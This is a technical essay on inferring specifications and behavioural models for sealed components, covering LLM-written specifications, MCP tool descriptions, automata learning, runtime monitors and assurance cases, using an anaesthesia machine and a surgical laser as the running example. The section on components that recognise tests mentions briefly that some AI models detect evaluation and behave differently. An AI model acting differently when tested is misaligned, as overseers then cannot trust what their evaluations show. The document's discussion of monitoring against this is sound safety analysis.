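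None of these scores measures whether a specification contains what the user needs, because the correct outputs come from running the function. To check that, somebody has to compare the specification with a statement of what the program is for. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that specifications generated from written problem descriptions matched the intent in 97.4 per cent of cases. A language model acting as judge had let through seven wrong specifications, and random testing caught two of them. The same study found postconditions that were too weak in 16 problems of CLEVER, a published benchmark, so reference specifications need checking too. However, benchmark descriptions are written to be complete, and a model has much less to work with when a manual has one sentence about requests.

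### When the code is wrong

Suppose the maker of the anaesthesia machine intended a timeout of 30 time steps, but a programmer typed 3. A language model that reads the code may write the postcondition "high oxygen returns at the third time step after the last request". The verifier proves it, and the specification now records the fault as intended behaviour. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses this effect deliberately in the first step of a repair method, where the model describes faulty code in a structured form and the description includes the defect.

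*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) therefore treats the written requirement as the standard and uses the code only for details such as variable names and loop structure. Faulty code should then fail verification against a faithful specification. If it passes, the specification is either too weak or a copy of the fault. If the specification required "thirty time steps", the proof for the anaesthesia machine would fail and expose the typing error.

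Language models do not always copy a program's faults into the specifications they write for it. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, built a set of 50 short C programs to test this and had DeepSeek-R1 write three specifications for each. They told it to add annotations describing the program's functional behaviour, and not to edit the code or return it without annotations. The model almost always detected the bugs and specified the intended behaviour, even without an explanation of the program's purpose.

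Thirty of the 50 programs are textbook exercises or famous algorithms, though. A model trained on many correct versions of binary search can infer what a faulty one should do. Textbooks don't give the right timeout for a particular anaesthesia machine, so the result probably does not hold for the details that matter at integration time.

An integrator also has a different interest from a developer, because the laser will meet the machine as it is. The safety proof therefore needs the three time steps that the code produces. A specification of the intended thirty would be false, and a prover that relied on it would approve a laser that causes a fire. The intention still matters because the maker may correct the fault in the next version, and a laser that waits for the early return of oxygen would then fail. It is best to use the behaviour as an assumption of the proof and raise the suspected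 fault separately with the maker.

### Without the source code

A prover cannot examine a sealed component. The guesser then works from the manual, the interface description and recorded runs, and the checker can only run the component. Oca would not work in its present form either, because it reads the code and inserts its checks there.

For the anaesthesia machine, a model might turn the manual's sentence into the candidate "after a request, the oxygen stays low". The run r t t t refutes it, so the model generates "the oxygen stays low for two time steps after a request", which no later run contradicts. Like a learned state machine that has passed conformance testing, this property is supported only by its tests.

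*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) notes that language models asked for postconditions typically ignore assumptions about the input, so the postconditions hold only for some inputs. For example, the manual's sentence about requests may be true only while the machine is ventilating a patient. An integrator should explicitly ask for preconditions too, then test the component both when they hold and when they don't.

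Models guess specifications better when the prompt includes examples. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested models on Verina, a set of 189 programming problems with hand-written reference specifications. When the prompt included test cases, the success rate of two specially trained models within four attempts rose from 90.5 to 96.8 per cent, and that of leading general models rose by 5 to 24 percentage points. An integrator can supply recorded runs as examples, but has to keep some of them out of the prompt to check the result. After seeing r t t t, a model could "repair" its candidate to "the oxygen stays low, except after exactly r t t t". This agrees with every run in the prompt, but a held-out run of r r t t t would refute it.

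Testing a repaired specification on the same data used to repair it can distort research results. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026), models repaired specifications using recorded steps that their first versions had got wrong. The original check of the repairs used the same 28 recorded steps that the prompt quoted, so a model could have passed by memorising them.

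Part of the scoring can be done without the code. Misu and colleagues' command replaces the function's body with fixed inputs and outputs and never examines the body, so an integrator could run it on input-output pairs recorded from a sealed component. This would show that the specification "the output is L or H" excludes nothing, but it could not prove that any specification is true of the component.

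### Descriptions of tools for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, for example to search files or update a calendar. These software tools can come from strangers and join the system only at the moment of use. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which programs called MCP servers offer tools. Each tool comes with a name, an input format and a description in ordinary language. The agent chooses tools using only this information, so it relies on the description in place of a supplied model, but the description lacks the formal structure a prover needs.

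MCP tool descriptions contain little about risk. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools. All had a description and an input format, but only 234 declared an output format, and 7 per cent of the descriptions mentioned anything relevant to security. Developers can also add hints on whether a tool only reads data, may destroy data, has no further effect when called again, or reaches outside systems. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted these hints for 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry in July 2026. About 26 per cent of the tools had none, and another 40 per cent shared one combination, which declares the tool harmless and repeatable. Nobody called the tools in this census, so it does not show whether the hints are true.

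Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code. They define a description as consistent if it claims the function that the code performs and discloses all of the code's side effects. The description must therefore over-approximate the side effects. In one of their examples, a weather tool's description doesn't disclose that the tool also stores the city the user asked about, updates a user profile and sends a report to an analytics service.

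Their program extracts each tool's code, along with the functions it calls, and prompts a language model to compare the code with the tool's description. The model found only 47 per cent of the real inconsistencies in a hand-checked sample when asked whether the two were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them but raised many false alarms. The program therefore asks both questions and, if the answers differ, asks the model to decide between them.

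Of 17,030 Python tools with a usable description, the program classed 1,907 (11.2 per cent) as inconsistent. The most common inconsistency, in 35 per cent of cases, was a description that included functions the code lacks. About a quarter of cases involved undisclosed side effects. Eight per cent of the servers accounted for 60 per cent of the inconsistent tools, so an integrator who finds one bad description has good reason to check the other tools on that server.

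The true share of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat higher. Shi and colleagues report that the program finds 97 per cent of inconsistent tools (its recall), but they measured this on a sample with equal numbers of passed and flagged tools. Of the 200 passed tools in that sample, 5 were actually inconsistent. At the same rate, the program would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools among the roughly 15,100 it passed in the full collection. After subtracting the false alarms, about 13 per cent of all the tools would be inconsistent, and the program would have found about 83 per cent of them.

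The method also needs the code, which an agent doesn't have when it calls a tool on somebody else's server, so the only option is to try the tool. ToolFuzz, a fuzzer for such tools, looks for differences between a tool's documentation and its behaviour. According to *PALADIN* (2025), it found more than twenty times as many such failures across 67 tools as prompting a model to look for them. Judging the outcome is also hard, because a tool can return a plausible answer that is wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited the tool collection ToolUniverse, using a language model to judge 63 tools. Two of the researchers then repeated 198 test cases on 15 of the tools by hand, and the audit reports only the results they confirmed.

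### Inferring contracts for tools

An agent can also improve a tool's description by trying the tool. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that calls each tool a limited number of times, works out which forms of call succeed, and adds examples to the tool's description. Like L*, this method learns by making queries, but a language model chooses them, and there is no guarantee that it has tried the ones that matter.

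*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) infers a small contract for each tool, stating what must be available before the call, what is available after it, and how risky the call is. A filter then uses the contracts to show the agent only the tool that the next step needs. In a test on 100 artificial tools for calendars, email and files, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1 per cent of 283 steps with contracts inferred from documentation, and in every step with contracts inferred from recorded runs. For example, models inferred from the documentation for a calendar search that it returns a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event, which appeared in the recordings.

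Agents succeeded in 98 per cent of 102 complete tasks with the learned contracts, 99 per cent with hand-written ones, and 77.5 per cent when they could see all 100 tools. The perfect score for recorded runs needs some caution because the recordings came mostly from the benchmark's own correct solutions, which the test also followed. The model had therefore probably seen the transitions it was tested on. Babu and Iyer add that real recordings may be sparse or miss rare behaviour.

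The risk labels were much less reliable. Given full documentation, models chose the right label for 67 per cent of the tools on average, hardly better than the 63 per cent they got right from the name alone. Recordings of successful runs would not necessarily help, since a recording of a file being deleted looks the same whether or not anyone can restore the file. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share anything.

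## Watching the learned property in operation and learning again

A learned property that has passed its tests can still be false, and the integrator may find out only when the system is in use. With the two-state hypothesis for the anaesthesia machine, for example, a model checker accepted a laser that fires for any length of time after a single request. A runtime monitor can keep the patient safe despite this error if it watches the right quantity and acts in time.

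### A monitor on the oxygen itself

The simplest monitor cuts the laser's power when the oxygen passes a limit (the trip level) and does not use the learned model. It reads the oxygen percentage from a sensor near the beam because the symbols L and H come too late. In the state machine, H appears in the same time step as the hazard, so a monitor that waited for H would act after the beam had met enriched oxygen.

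Some time always passes between the oxygen reaching the trip level and the beam going off. The sensor has to respond, the monitor has to take its next reading, and the laser has to shut down. Let d be the longest this can take in total, v the fastest rate at which the oxygen near the beam can rise, e the largest sensor error, and S the concentration below which the beam is safe. A monitor with trip level c prevents the fire if

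c + e + v·d < S

When the reading reaches c, the true concentration may already be c + e, and it can rise by at most v·d before the beam is off.

Suppose the beam is safe below 30 per cent oxygen, and that after the timeout the oxygen level climbs from 21 towards 60 per cent along the curve 60 − 39e^(−t/10), with t in seconds. It rises fastest at the start, by 3.9 percentage points per second. With a trip level of 25 per cent and a sensor error of at most one point, the condition holds if the beam switches off within about one second of the sensor reading 25 per cent.

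If the laser relies on the two-state hypothesis, sends one request and keeps firing, the oxygen starts to rise at the third time step. The reading passes 25 per cent within 1.4 seconds, even if the sensor reads one point too low. A second later the beam is off, with the oxygen at about 29 per cent. The patient is unharmed even though the model was wrong. The safety argument uses only the sensor, the shutdown time and the rate of rise.

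Some gas analysers draw their sample through a tube, which can make them too slow for any trip level to work. Ordinary air can read as high as 22 per cent, so a lower trip level would cause false alarms. With a trip level of 22 per cent and a total delay of three seconds, the oxygen may reach almost 33 per cent before the beam goes off. With such a sensor, the laser has to stop before the oxygen starts to rise, which requires a correct prediction from a model.

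The sensor can also fail. If it sticks at 21 per cent, the monitor never acts. One remedy is to let the laser fire only after the monitor has recorded a high reading falling in response to a request, because a stuck sensor cannot produce that change. The monitor should also cut the beam when readings stop arriving. Neither measure helps if the sensor sticks in the middle of an operation, so a second, independent sensor is worth having.

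Even with a monitor, the quality of the model affects how well the system works. A laser designed around the two-state hypothesis would shut off in the middle of every operation that lasts more than two time steps, and surgeons would soon want to disable the monitor. A laser designed around the three-state model repeats its request in time, so the monitor should hardly ever act. Shutting down is also a safe response only for devices that can stop at any moment, which includes a laser but not a ventilator.

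### Following the learned model

A monitor can also check the learned model. Bertolino, Calabrò and colleagues describe never-stop learning, in which a program records the messages between the components and retraces them through the states of the current model. If no state is consistent with what the component did, the model and the component differ.

After r, the monitor moves to the second state of the two-state hypothesis, which predicts L for every time step. The first two time steps give L, but the third gives H, and the monitor reports a mismatch. The recorded run r t t t, with outputs L L L H, is the counterexample that L* needs to build the correct model. But the mismatch appears at the same moment as the hazard, so this monitor cannot protect the first patient and has to run alongside the monitor on the oxygen.

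Monitoring the learned property detects some changes that the oxygen monitor ignores. Suppose a monitor uses the three-state model and starts in the middle of an operation, without knowing the machine's state. It keeps a list of the possible states, at first E, A and B. A quiet time step with low oxygen (output L) cannot start from E, so it leaves B and E as the possible present states. A second such step leaves only E, and a third leaves none. Three in a row therefore contradict the model, perhaps because an update has lengthened the timeout. A longer timeout would not make the laser less safe, but it would keep the patient on low oxygen for longer than expected.

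What the system should do depends on which comparison fails.

| What the monitor compares | Deviation | Response for the laser |
|---|---|---|
| The oxygen reading with the trip level | The reading passes 25 per cent or stops arriving | Cut the beam |
| The laser's next message with the sequences that the learner covered | The message would go beyond them | Block the message and alert the staff |
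| The machine's outputs with the model's predictions | No state of the model fits | Fall back to a request before every time step, and save the run for the learner |

Blocking has the advantage of acting before the component does anything unexpected. It also keeps the system within the behaviour that was learned, which is necessary when the model is partial.

A mismatch can come from a fault in the connection even when the model is right. If the network loses a request, for example, a monitor on the laser's side records an r that the machine never received, and the oxygen then seems to rise too early. A learner that accepted this run as a counterexample would be trying to fit contradictory answers. So the integrator should first repeat the run on a spare machine and, if that machine behaves as the model predicts, look for the fault in the connection.

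### CONNECT and the weather station

CONNECT, a European research project that ran from February 2009 to the end of 2012, tried to automate the whole sequence from finding a component to monitoring it. As Grace, Blair and Issarny explain, it aimed to let systems that use different protocols work together by generating the software between them on the spot. The researchers called this software *emergent middleware*; middleware is the layer of software that carries messages between programs.

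*Deliverable D6.4* (Andriescu, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2013), the project's final assessment, describes the main test case, a forest fire near a border. A command centre in one country has to use the neighbouring country's drones, cameras, weather services and positioning systems.

The sequence begins with *discovery*, in which a program listens for the announcements that systems broadcast on the network and extracts each system's interface description. The description lists the operations and their parameters, but usually omits the system's purpose and the order in which a client must call the operations.

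Bennaceur, Issarny and colleagues (2013), in *Machine learning for emergent middleware*, use text classification to identify a system's purpose. They split names such as GetWeatherStation into separate words and count how often each word occurs. A classifier trained on labelled interface descriptions then assigns the system to a category, such as weather services. They accept some errors at this step because a system placed in the wrong category will fail the more detailed checks that follow. But if the classifier fails to recognise a weather station, those checks cannot catch the error because the later steps never consider that system.

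*Automata learning* then supplies the order of the calls. The learner for the weather station needed 258 output queries and 31 seconds on a laptop. To read a sensor, a client has to create a set of properties and a session, request the station, authenticate itself and request the sensor. The parameter types alone would allow a client to request the sensor as soon as it has the station, but in the learned model the station refuses until the client has authenticated. Authentication in the model also applies only to the station object the client holds, so a client that requests a new one has to authenticate again.

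A learner cannot distinguish an error message from a weather report because both are just outputs, so Bennaceur and colleagues add information about which operations achieve the system's purpose. An integrator who learned a model of the anaesthesia machine would likewise have to specify that H is dangerous while the beam is on.

*Synthesis* produces a mediator, a program that translates between the two systems. Bencomo, Bennaceur and colleagues describe a version of this step in *The Role of Models@run.time in Supporting On-the-fly Interoperability*. The command centre asks for the weather in one call, but the station offers temperature and humidity separately. An ontology records that weather information includes both. The synthesis program finds two possible translations, with temperature first or humidity first, and a model checker confirms that the centre, the mediator and the station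 can finish their exchange together. If several translations pass, the synthesis program picks one at random.

The order of the two calls does not matter for a weather report. If the calls were "lower the oxygen" and "fire the laser", both orders might still let every participant finish, and one would burn the patient. The synthesis rules out deadlocks, but it does not check safety requirements that nobody has written down. The same concern applies to the drone in the forest-fire scenario. The centre sends only movement commands, while the drone also expects commands to take off and land, so the mediator adds them. Neither model covers whether the drone can land safely where it is.

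### What CONNECT monitored and measured

Once the mediator was running, the project's software monitored several limits. The drone had to be ready to take off within 10 seconds of the login, and no more than 500 messages could pass in any 30 seconds. A security program checked the drone's stored position every 10 milliseconds and ignored any command that would send the drone into a forbidden area.

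These functions can interfere with each other. When the message load approached its limit, the monitor signalled the other programs to send fewer messages, and the security program then checked the drone's position less often. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between checks if they are 10 milliseconds apart, and 10 metres if they are a second apart. The margin around the forbidden area has to allow for the longest interval, just as the oxygen monitor's trip level has to allow for its longest delay.

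The final assessment reports few measurements. Andriescu and colleagues found that discovery produced errors when a couple of hundred systems started at the same time, but not when they started gradually. They also replaced the weather service with a new version while the system was running, without consequences. They attribute this to the service being stateless, meaning that it keeps no information from one request to the next. A machine with a timeout does keep state, so replacing it in the middle of an operation could have consequences.

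They describe the learned models as accurate, but they checked this only by inspecting the models by hand. An inspector can see that a model of a weather station makes sense. The two-state model of the anaesthesia machine also makes sense and agrees with the manual.

It is doubtful that the loop from monitoring back to learning ever ran in the forest-fire scenario. Bertolino and colleagues were still implementing it in the project's third year. Bennaceur and colleagues list it as future work, as do Bencomo and colleagues. *Project Final Report* (Grousset, Issarny and colleagues, 2013) lists the learner among the programs the monitor can work with, but also concludes that self-adapting middleware needs further research. Andriescu and colleagues describe limits on speed, message load and the drone's position, but breaking one of these limits is not evidence that a learned state machine is wrong.

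CONNECT therefore showed that the steps work together and that learning can be fast enough to use when systems meet. It did not show that a learned model was complete, or that a combination of systems was free of hazards that none of them has alone.

### When a learned model expires

A learned model describes one version of a component, with particular settings, through one abstraction layer. The integrator should store the version number with the model and treat the model as invalid for any new version until somebody has repeated the checks. If a hospital can adjust the anaesthesia machine's timeout, a model learned with one timeout setting is wrong for the others.

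Many remote services change without announcing a new version, and then only a monitor can reveal the change. A model may also become inadequate when the component stays the same but the equipment around it changes. For example, a new laser may send messages that the learner never tried, or a worn valve may respond more slowly.

Developers who control the whole system, such as those of Springer's online conference system, can learn a new model after every change. Neubauer, Steffen and colleagues point out in *Automated continuous quality assurance* that comparing successive models shows which parts have remained stable. Bainczyk describes a similar framework that learns models of running web applications and verifies properties on them. An integrator of bought components can make the same comparison only with a test copy of the new version, ideally obtained before the update reaches the operating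 theatre.

A new model must also be verified, because an update that looks harmless can invalidate an old verdict. If the maker shortened the timeout from three time steps to two, even the laser that repeats its request every two time steps would fire in high oxygen. For large models, repeating the whole analysis may take too long while the system is running. To save time, Grousset and colleagues describe a program for models with probabilities that divides the model into groups of states that can all reach each other, finds the groups that the change affects, and reuses the earlier results for the rest.

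### What relearning costs

After an update, the old outputs no longer count as evidence, because they came from a different version, but the old table still shows which runs are worth repeating. Suppose an update moves the anaesthesia machine's timeout from the third time step to the fourth. The eight runs that filled the final table included r t t t t. The old version output L L L H H and the new one outputs L L L L H, so repeating this one run reveals the change.

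A learner that started again from scratch would first return to the two-state hypothesis. A tester using the W-method would have to set k = 2 and run 23 tests to be certain of refuting it. After that, both learners need the same ten runs, with 48 inputs in total, to fill the table for the new machine. Reusing the old model therefore shortens the search for the counterexample here but does not reduce the number of queries.

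The number of tests saved this way grows quickly with the length of the timeout. If the timeout moved from the fifteenth time step to the sixteenth, a tester with no earlier model would need k = 14 and 98,303 tests. The old table already contains a run with one request and 28 time steps, which would reveal any change to the timeout. Known models also reduced testing in the TLS experiments by Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues.

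Repeating the old runs takes little time, even for a large component. For Hendriks's measurement driver, one query for each combination of state and input would take about 1.7 hours at the speed of his learner, roughly a tenth of the time it took to learn the model.

None of this helps with new behaviour that the old runs do not exercise. If the update made the machine ignore requests after ten in a row, the old table would not reveal it, because none of its runs contains more than three consecutive requests. To rule out such additions, the integrator has to run the same conformance tests as for an unfamiliar component.

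*LearnLib* (Frohme, Howar and Steffen, 2025) describes how the current version of the learning library that CONNECT used can take counterexamples from a monitor and continue with the same learner, without losing its progress. According to the paper, a monitor may detect a deviation only after days of operation, which produces an extremely long run. Such a counterexample can take a lot of computation to process, so the paper uses a learning algorithm designed for long runs.

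A long run is a minor problem for a program that runs faster than real time. For a physical device that advances one time step per second, a day of operation is a run of 86,400 inputs. Finding the wrong assumption by binary search takes about 17 queries, each of which replays the rest of the run from some point. In total, the replays take about one day if the cause lies shortly before the deviation and about 16 days if it lies near the beginning of the run. The monitor should therefore also record any reset or other event that returns the component to a known state, so that the learner can discard everything before it.

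### Components that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a component behaves under test as it does in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The cars met the limits during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The accusation covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen admitted it.

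On a test bench the wheels turn but the steering wheel stays still. In automata learning terms, the test held one input constant, and the software used this to distinguish the test from normal driving. A learner whose inputs included turning the steering wheel might have found the difference. It is therefore sensible to make tests resemble real use, for example by connecting the component to those it normally works with and varying the date.

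It cannot settle the matter, because the tester does not know what the component uses as its sign. Suppose the anaesthesia machine kept the oxygen low indefinitely whenever it had restarted more than once in the past hour. In a hospital it restarts once a day, so the timeout is active. A learner resets it before every query, so nearly all the answers would come from a machine without a timeout. L* would return the two-state hypothesis, and the W-method would confirm it for any k. The W-method's guarantee requires each reset to return the machine to the same initial state, but here the record of recent restarts survives the reset.

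Random sampling does not help either, because the component's behaviour depends on whether it is under test or in use. A component could also change its behaviour only after receiving one particular 64-bit message. Trying every possible message at a thousand queries per second would take about 585 million years.

A component may behave this way without intent to deceive. Many devices have a maintenance mode, and an anaesthesia machine attached to an artificial lung might detect that no patient is present and switch the timeout off. Some AI models can also detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so the same caution applies to properties learned by questioning them.

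Monitoring is a better defence than further queries because it observes the component in use, when there is no test for it to recognise. The Volkswagen case came to light this way. Engineers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on ordinary roads and reported in 2014 that they were far above the laboratory results. A monitor that follows a learned model similarly compares the component's behaviour in use with its behaviour under test. If the anaesthesia machine had hidden its timeout from the learner, its behaviour during the first long operation would contradict the two-state model.

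The monitor's measurements have to be independent of the component. A monitor that took its emissions readings from the engine's own software would depend on the program it was checking. The numbers in the timing condition have to be independent too. If the integrator estimated the fastest rise in oxygen from test runs, a machine that behaved differently in use could raise the oxygen faster than the estimate and defeat the monitor. The rate should come from something the software cannot change, such as the largest flow the oxygen valve can pass.

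Monitors also cannot detect or prevent some harms. The equipment in the cars measured nitrogen oxides that had already left the exhaust, so it could prevent only later emissions. An oxygen sensor can protect the patient from fire, but it would not detect the anaesthesia machine sending the patient's records to a stranger.

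## What an inferred property can count for in an assurance case

The integrator now has a three-state model of the anaesthesia machine, a list of passed tests, a model checker's result and a monitor on the oxygen. The learned model's weight in the assurance case depends on what it is used for.

### Evidence, guarded assumption or search aid

A learned property serves as *evidence* when the safety claim would lose its support if the property were false. For example, a laser that repeats its request every two time steps and has no monitor is safe only if the learned model is right about those inputs.

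An inferred property serves as a *guarded assumption* when the designers build on it but something else keeps the system safe if it is false. The oxygen monitor guards the learned model, provided that none of the monitor's numbers comes from the model. The model's accuracy still matters for safety because it affects how often the monitor has to act, and no safety device works every time. Suppose the monitor fails once in 1,000 attempts, and a hospital performs 1,000 long laser operations a year. The beam will meet enriched oxygen about once a year if the model is wrong and the oxygen rises in every operation, but about once a century if the model is right and the monitor has to act in only one operation in a hundred.

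An inferred property serves as a *search aid* when a trustworthy check follows and the assurance case relies only on that check. Examples are the guesses made by the solvers that Rushby wants to use at integration time, the assumptions that L* generates for a model checker that has complete models, and a fault that a learned model predicts and the real component then reproduces.

The same property can play different roles in an assurance case, depending on how it was checked. If a language model guesses a property and a prover confirms it from the machine code, the guess served only as a search aid. If the guess has only passed tests, the case must either count it as evidence or guard against its being wrong. The integrator should therefore state the role of each learned property in the case.

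### Doubt in the evidence and none in the reasoning

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, divides the steps of an argument into two kinds. An *evidential step* goes from observations to a claim. People weigh the observations and accept the claim once the weight passes a threshold. A *reasoning step* goes from claims to another claim, and Rushby wants it to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims it rests on are.

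He gives two reasons for making the steps deductive. First, assurance cases are too large to grasp whole, so reviewers need to check them one step at a time, and deductive steps allow this. Second, if a step supports its conclusion without proving it, nobody can estimate the size of the gap. Some missing assumption would close the gap, and an author who knows anything about that assumption should write it down.

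Passing 15 tests suggests, but does not prove, that the machine behaves like the three-state model. With the W-method, the missing assumption is that the machine has at most one more state than the model. If that holds, and the machine is deterministic and resets reliably, the conclusion can be proved.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a claim about "something measured", here that the machine passed 15 tests, from a claim about "something useful", here that it behaves like the model. A theory connects the two, and a *side-claim* states the conditions under which the theory applies. The assumed bound on the number of states would be part of the side-claim.

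This makes the bound explicit but provides no evidence for it. The doubt is now about a premise that nobody has measured, instead of about the reasoning. Making the bound explicit is still worthwhile, because a reviewer might find "passed all 15 tests" reassuring but is likely to question "has at most four states".

Other learned properties fit the scheme less well. To use a model built from recordings by state merging, the integrator would have to assume that the recordings distinguish all the machine's states, which is almost as hard to establish as the conclusion. For random sampling, the integrator has to assume that the laser sends sequences like the tester's.

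Less dangerous functions may need less evidence. Rushby accepts a lower threshold for a claim in that case but advises against deleting it, because that would leave a gap in the reasoning. If the model only drives a status display in the corridor, an integrator might accept the bound on the maker's word, but the bound should still appear in the argument.

### How much a passed test weighs

Rushby recommends weighing evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. I. J. Good used the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it has no weight.

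Suppose an integrator thinks the anaesthesia machine is equally likely to keep the oxygen low forever or to raise it after a timeout at the fifteenth time step. All 5,299 random sequences of 16 inputs then agree with the first possibility. This result is certain if the oxygen stays low forever, but it is also 92 per cent probable if the machine has the fifteen-step timeout, so the integrator's confidence that the oxygen stays low forever should rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. If the alternative had been a timeout at the third step, the same tests would have practically ruled it out, because a machine with that timeout had practically no chance of producing this result.

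The 15 W-method tests are conclusive for machines within the bound. A larger machine may differ from the model only on sequences longer than any of the tests, and the tests provide no evidence against that possibility.

More tests of the same kind add little, because after many passes another pass is unsurprising. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given only the first, but unsurprising if the claim is true. Better evidence would come from running the machine once for as long as the longest operation, getting the maker's written answer about timeouts, or examining recordings from hospitals.

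Their example of a mismatch between the measured claim and the useful one comes from wartime aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. But planes hit in the engine often did not return, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines. Recordings of an anaesthesia machine can mislead in the same way. If surgeons avoid long laser operations because of earlier trouble with the oxygen, the recordings will contain only short, trouble-free operations.

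### For and against accepting a learned model

The main argument for accepting a learned model is that the alternatives may be worse. If the hospital refuses to connect the devices, the patient's safety depends on the anaesthetist remembering to keep the oxygen low. If it connects them without a model, nobody can search the combination for faults, whereas even a very incomplete learned model can reveal a real hazard.

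Supplied models are inexact too. Esterle and colleagues discuss *digital twins*, simulations that run alongside a physical system to predict its behaviour. The predictions can never be completely accurate, because sensors are noisy and simulations are approximate. They suggest a monitor that checks whether the differences between predicted and observed behaviour stay within the expected range.

*Understanding* (2026) relates assurance to the philosopher Catherine Elgin's "felicitous falsehoods", untrue statements that aid understanding. It finds them in models' assumptions, and allows a case to justify them through side-claims and assessments of confidence. The two-state hypothesis may be an example, because it is false but gives the right answer for a laser that repeats its request every two time steps. The side-claim would be that, while the beam is on, three time steps never pass without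 a request reaching the machine. However, only someone who already knows about the timeout could write that side-claim.

The case against giving weight to an inferred property starts with how little integrators know about a sealed component. Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding of how a system works to be the essence of justified confidence. They also show that testing achieves little without it. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about 50 per cent. Engineers who were already 95 per cent confident that it contained no critical faults could expect about 10n further hours without failure. That prior confidence comes from knowing how the developers built and verified the system, which the supplier of a sealed component does not disclose.

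A learned model can also look more authoritative than it is. A three-state diagram resembles a design document, so a reader may forget that it summarises a few dozen short runs. If integrators and assessors readily accept learned models, suppliers may have less reason to write their own.

On balance, a learned model is acceptable as a guarded assumption whenever the guard is independent of it. It is acceptable as the only evidence for a safety claim if the rest of the system uses the component in so few ways that testers can try them all, or if evidence from outside the tests supports the bound on the component's states. If neither condition holds for a dangerous function, the integrator needs more information from the maker or a different component.

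### A short argument for the laser

The following argument is for the laser that repeats r every two time steps.

| Line | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | While the laser fires, the oxygen at the beam stays below 30 per cent | Lines 2, 3, 4 and 7 together, or line 8 alone |
| 2. Use | The laser sends r before firing and again every two time steps, and every request arrives | The laser maker's model and tests of the connection |
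| 3. Learned model | On these inputs the three-state model always outputs L | A model checker |
| 4. Match | The machine gives the same outputs as the model on every input sequence | Lines 5 and 6 and the proof of the W-method |
| 5. Test results | The machine passed all 15 tests for k = 1 | The test log |
| 6. Bound | The machine has at most four states, is deterministic and returns to the same state at every reset | Assumption |
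| 7. Meaning of L | Output L means less than 30 per cent oxygen at the beam | Measurements with a gas analyser |
| 8. Monitor | If the reading reaches 25 per cent, the beam goes off before the oxygen reaches 30 | Sensor error of at most 1 point, shutdown within 1 second, and a rise of at most 3.9 points per second, from the largest flow through the valve |
| 9. Remaining doubt | The evidence does not support line 6, and lines 7 and 8 may share an error in the gas analyser | None |

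Suppose the bound in line 6 is wrong because the maker has added a precaution against devices that never stop sending requests. After ten requests without a return to high oxygen, the machine ignores further requests until the oxygen has risen. It needs 31 states to count the requests and time steps, but it still passes all 15 tests because none has more than six inputs.

The laser's tenth request arrives after 18 time steps, and the machine ignores the eleventh. At the 21st time step the oxygen rises while the beam is on. Lines 2, 3, 5 and 7 are still true. The proof of the W-method is also still valid, but it no longer applies to this machine, so line 4 is false and the argument from the learned model fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which summarises categories from Bloomfield and Rushby, calls this interior doubt, meaning that the reasoning is valid but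 does not hold in the context of use.

Line 8 does not depend on lines 2 to 7, so the monitor cuts the beam and the patient is unharmed. But the monitor would interrupt every operation longer than 20 time steps, and the patient would depend on it working each time. If the network loses a request, line 2 fails instead, and again only the monitor prevents the fire.

Rushby advises assessing each body of evidence on its own before arguing for using them together. Doing so here reveals a shared weakness. If the integrator used the same gas analyser to check the meaning of L and to calibrate the monitor's sensor, and that analyser reads five percentage points too low, line 7 may be false and the monitor will act only when the oxygen has reached 30 per cent. A second analyser would remove this doubt cheaply. The bound is harder to support, but running the real laser's messages for as long as the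 longest operation would have exposed the ten-request limit.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) concludes that if confidence in every premise and every inference is justified, so is confidence in the conclusion, and no separate argument about confidence is needed. By that standard, the integrator should work further on line 6 before adding to lines that already have good support.

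### What standards and law ask about parts from outside

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a category called the *safety element out of context* for parts that their makers develop without a particular vehicle in mind, using assumptions about how the parts will be used. The integrator has to check that those assumptions hold in the actual vehicle, so the category helps little with a component whose maker has not written them down.

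IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, addresses a case closer to the sealed component. Its term *software of unknown provenance* covers generally available software that was not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. The device manufacturer must state what it requires of such software and, depending on the risk, review the supplier's published list of known faults. A learned model could help check whether the software meets those requirements, but it is an open question whether an assessor would accept one in place of missing records. The same is true under ISO 26262.

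Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act applies to the suppliers of inputs to high-risk AI systems as well as the systems' operators, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component for it must make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, text as of 27 July 2026). Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

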